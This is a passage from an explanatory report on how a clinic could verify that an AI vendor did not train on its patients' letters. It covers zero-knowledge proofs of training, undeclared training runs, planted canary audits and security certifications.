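Verifiable Fine-Tuning does cover the training steps, and its proving times look almost practical. At 64 letters per step, one pass over the vendor's 100,000 synthetic letters would take 1,563 steps, or about seven hours of proving at the faster rate. That speed is hard to reconcile with the results of Liang and colleagues, who needed at least 41 seconds to prove one pass over 512 tokens without any learning. A step in Verifiable Fine-Tuning covers up to 64 texts of 2,048 tokens each and includes the weight update. More hardware can't explain a gap that large, so either the base model was very small or the proof leaves out much of the computation.

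Proofs can also contain errors. Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) found in *ZKBoost* that some earlier proofs of training and prediction left gaps that a cheating provider could exploit. Proof systems do arithmetic that wraps around at a large number, like a clock, and a dishonest prover can trigger the wrap to make a false model look valid. Their system closes this gap for XGBoost, a popular method for predicting from tables, so a vendor that trained such a model on a synthetic table could prove that it did.

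*OVIG* (2026) describes proof systems as still too resource-intensive for routine training of large language models. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits where the parties trust only cryptography, and sampling or secure hardware for continuous checking.

Proofs about a finished model may help the clinic sooner. In Liang and colleagues' method, the vendor commits to its weights before the auditor picks any text, so it can't swap in a cleaner model after seeing the text. The vendor then proves how well the committed model predicts each text, without revealing the weights. An auditor who had planted a marked story could compare the model's predictions for the drawn version with those for alternatives that were never used. At 131 seconds per version, scoring 100 versions on a 13-billion-parameter model would take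 under four hours, and scoring 10,000 would take 15 days. These times are sums of benchmarks for the individual operations, so a complete system may be slower.

### Where the proof stops

If the vendor commits to its 100,000 synthetic letters and flawlessly proves that it trained the writing assistant on them, the clinic still doesn't know what the letters were made from. Each letter might carry a source tag such as "synthetic, in-house generator", but the proof would confirm only that nobody had changed the tag since the commitment.

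To close this gap, the vendor would have to prove the generation step too. If a public model with 13 billion parameters wrote the letters, proving them all at 131 seconds each would take about 152 days on one graphics processor, or a day and a half on 100. This rough extrapolation assumes that a letter and its prompt fit into 512 tokens. The vendor would also have to prove that it picked each word according to a fixed random seed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* calls such proofs prohibitively expensive for models with tens of billions of parameters. If the vendor fine-tuned the generator, it would have to prove that training as well.

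Even then, a proof covers only computation. It can show that a prompt with a certain hash went into the model, but it can't rule out that the engineer who wrote the prompt had read twenty of the clinic's letters first.

A vendor could also cheat through a second, undeclared run. In the simplest case, it proves a clean training run and then sells a different model. The clinic can guard against this by demanding a proof, available from other proof systems, that the assistant's answers come from the committed weights. It is harder to guard against a vendor that secretly runs a generator on the clinic's letters and logs the output as a purchased dataset. The vendor could also begin the declared run from weights that had already learned from the letters. *Training Witnesses* excludes that case by assumption, on the grounds that the verifier can inspect the starting weights. Inspection may catch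 gross cheating, but tests on a finished model seldom reveal whether it learned from a single letter.

Researchers studying arms-control-style agreements for AI have looked for ways to detect undeclared training runs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that chips store occasional snapshots of the weights they hold, and that developers supply a valid training transcript for every snapshot inspectors pick. A hidden run would leave snapshots without a transcript. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in 2025 that logging on individual chips was one to five years away. The snapshot scheme is meant for very large training runs on registered chips, but a vendor can fine-tune a small generator on 10,000 letters with one ordinary server, which inspectors would have no reason to monitor.

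### Proving that a letter was not used

A single log entry containing the hash of Mrs Adler's letter would prove that the vendor used it. Proving that the vendor didn't use it requires showing that nothing in the committed data matches the letter, that the committed data is everything the vendor trained on, and that both statements also hold for every upstream dataset and model.

The first of these is possible now, at least for small datasets. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used 1,020 flower photographs to show how a copyright holder could check a training set. The trainer proved that the features of every photograph were dissimilar to those of the copyright holder's work, without revealing the photographs. The check cost $108, or about ten cents per image. If the price were the same for text, checking 100,000 synthetic letters would cost about $10,000.

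The answer depends on what counts as similar. Exact hashes don't work here, because deleting one comma changes a letter's hash. A looser measure could miss a thorough rewrite of Mrs Adler's letter and match another patient's real letter about the same type of tumour.

No proof about a committed dataset can show that the dataset is complete, so it may be easier to guard the letters than to account for everything the vendor computes. The clinic could encrypt its letters and release the key only to an attested program that stores and displays them and has no function for exporting them or training on them. The vendor's other software could then never read the letters, so the clinic wouldn't need to know what else the vendor trained. This design is inferred from what secure hardware can do and has not been tested. It would have to be in place before the first letter arrived, and it would fail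 if someone broke the chip's protection or a doctor pasted a letter into a support request.

### Seeding accounts with canaries

Logs and proofs cover what the vendor declares. Planted canaries can also reveal undeclared training runs, because they leave traces whether or not anyone logged the run. A seeded audit would plant canaries across many customers' accounts, all covered by the same commitment. None of the canary studies described earlier tested this design, so what follows is inferred from their results.

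A trusted third party, such as a hospital association or a regulator, writes letters about invented patients, or canaries. It places the letters for a random half of them in customers' accounts and keeps the rest as controls. It publishes the Merkle root of the full list so that nobody can accuse it of inventing the canaries after the fact. When the vendor releases a new model or hands over synthetic data, the third party checks whether the planted patients score higher than the controls.

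It is much better to repeat a few canaries often than to plant many once or twice. In the Enron email experiments of Mitchell and colleagues, a test on synthetic text flagged 16.6% of canaries that appeared three times and 40.2% of those that appeared ten times, at a threshold that flagged 10% of controls. At these rates, if the third party wants an 80% chance of detecting use and accepts a 1% chance of a false accusation, it would need about 530 planted and 530 control patients with three copies of each canary, and about 1,600 fake letters. With ten copies, it would need about 40 of each and 400 fake letters.

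Ten copies of a canary made up one in 46,600 of the Enron emails. A vendor with 10,000 letters from each of 1,000 clinics holds ten million, so each canary would need about 215 copies to reach the same share. Forty canaries would take 8,600 letters, or about nine per clinic. No single clinic could run this audit, but a group could do it with little effort.

This estimate is optimistic in two ways. First, the vendor would probably remove exact duplicates, so each copy would need its own wording, as if different doctors had written about the same patient. That would weaken the trace by an unknown amount. Second, the calculation assumes that the auditor gets the synthetic letters. If the auditor had only the final model, the excess might shrink from 30 percentage points to three, because those letters are a small part of its training data. The third party would then need about 2,300 planted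 patients and 490,000 fake letters, and the vendor would notice because that is 5% of everything it holds.

Invented patients in live medical software are also a hazard, because a nurse might book an appointment for one or a researcher might count one as real. The third party could open dummy accounts instead, but a vendor that trained only on its largest customers' data would leave those accounts out.

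Even an audit with moderate power could deter cheating. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer lies only if it expects not to be caught. A vendor that knew of such audits, but not which patients were invented, would risk being caught with every model it released.

### What evaluators and certificates already check

Outside evaluators test some of the largest AI models before release. They mainly examine what a model can do and how it behaves, not whose records were used to train it. A firm that sells letter-writing software to clinics probably wouldn't have an outside evaluator.

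That firm is more likely to have a security certificate. A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion on whether a company's controls, such as those for security and confidentiality, are well designed, and the fuller version also covers whether they worked over a period of months. ISO/IEC 27001 certifies that a company manages information security systematically. Both are useful evidence that strangers can't get at Mrs Adler's letter, but neither is designed to show whether the vendor put the letter into a generator it runs itself.

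ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI systems, comes closest because its controls include recording where training data came from. A certificate shows that an assessor found a suitable process in place, not that anyone traced a particular model's data back to its sources. If the clinic wants that tracing done, its contract has to require it and include the right to see the lineage log and a record of every program that read the clinic's letters.
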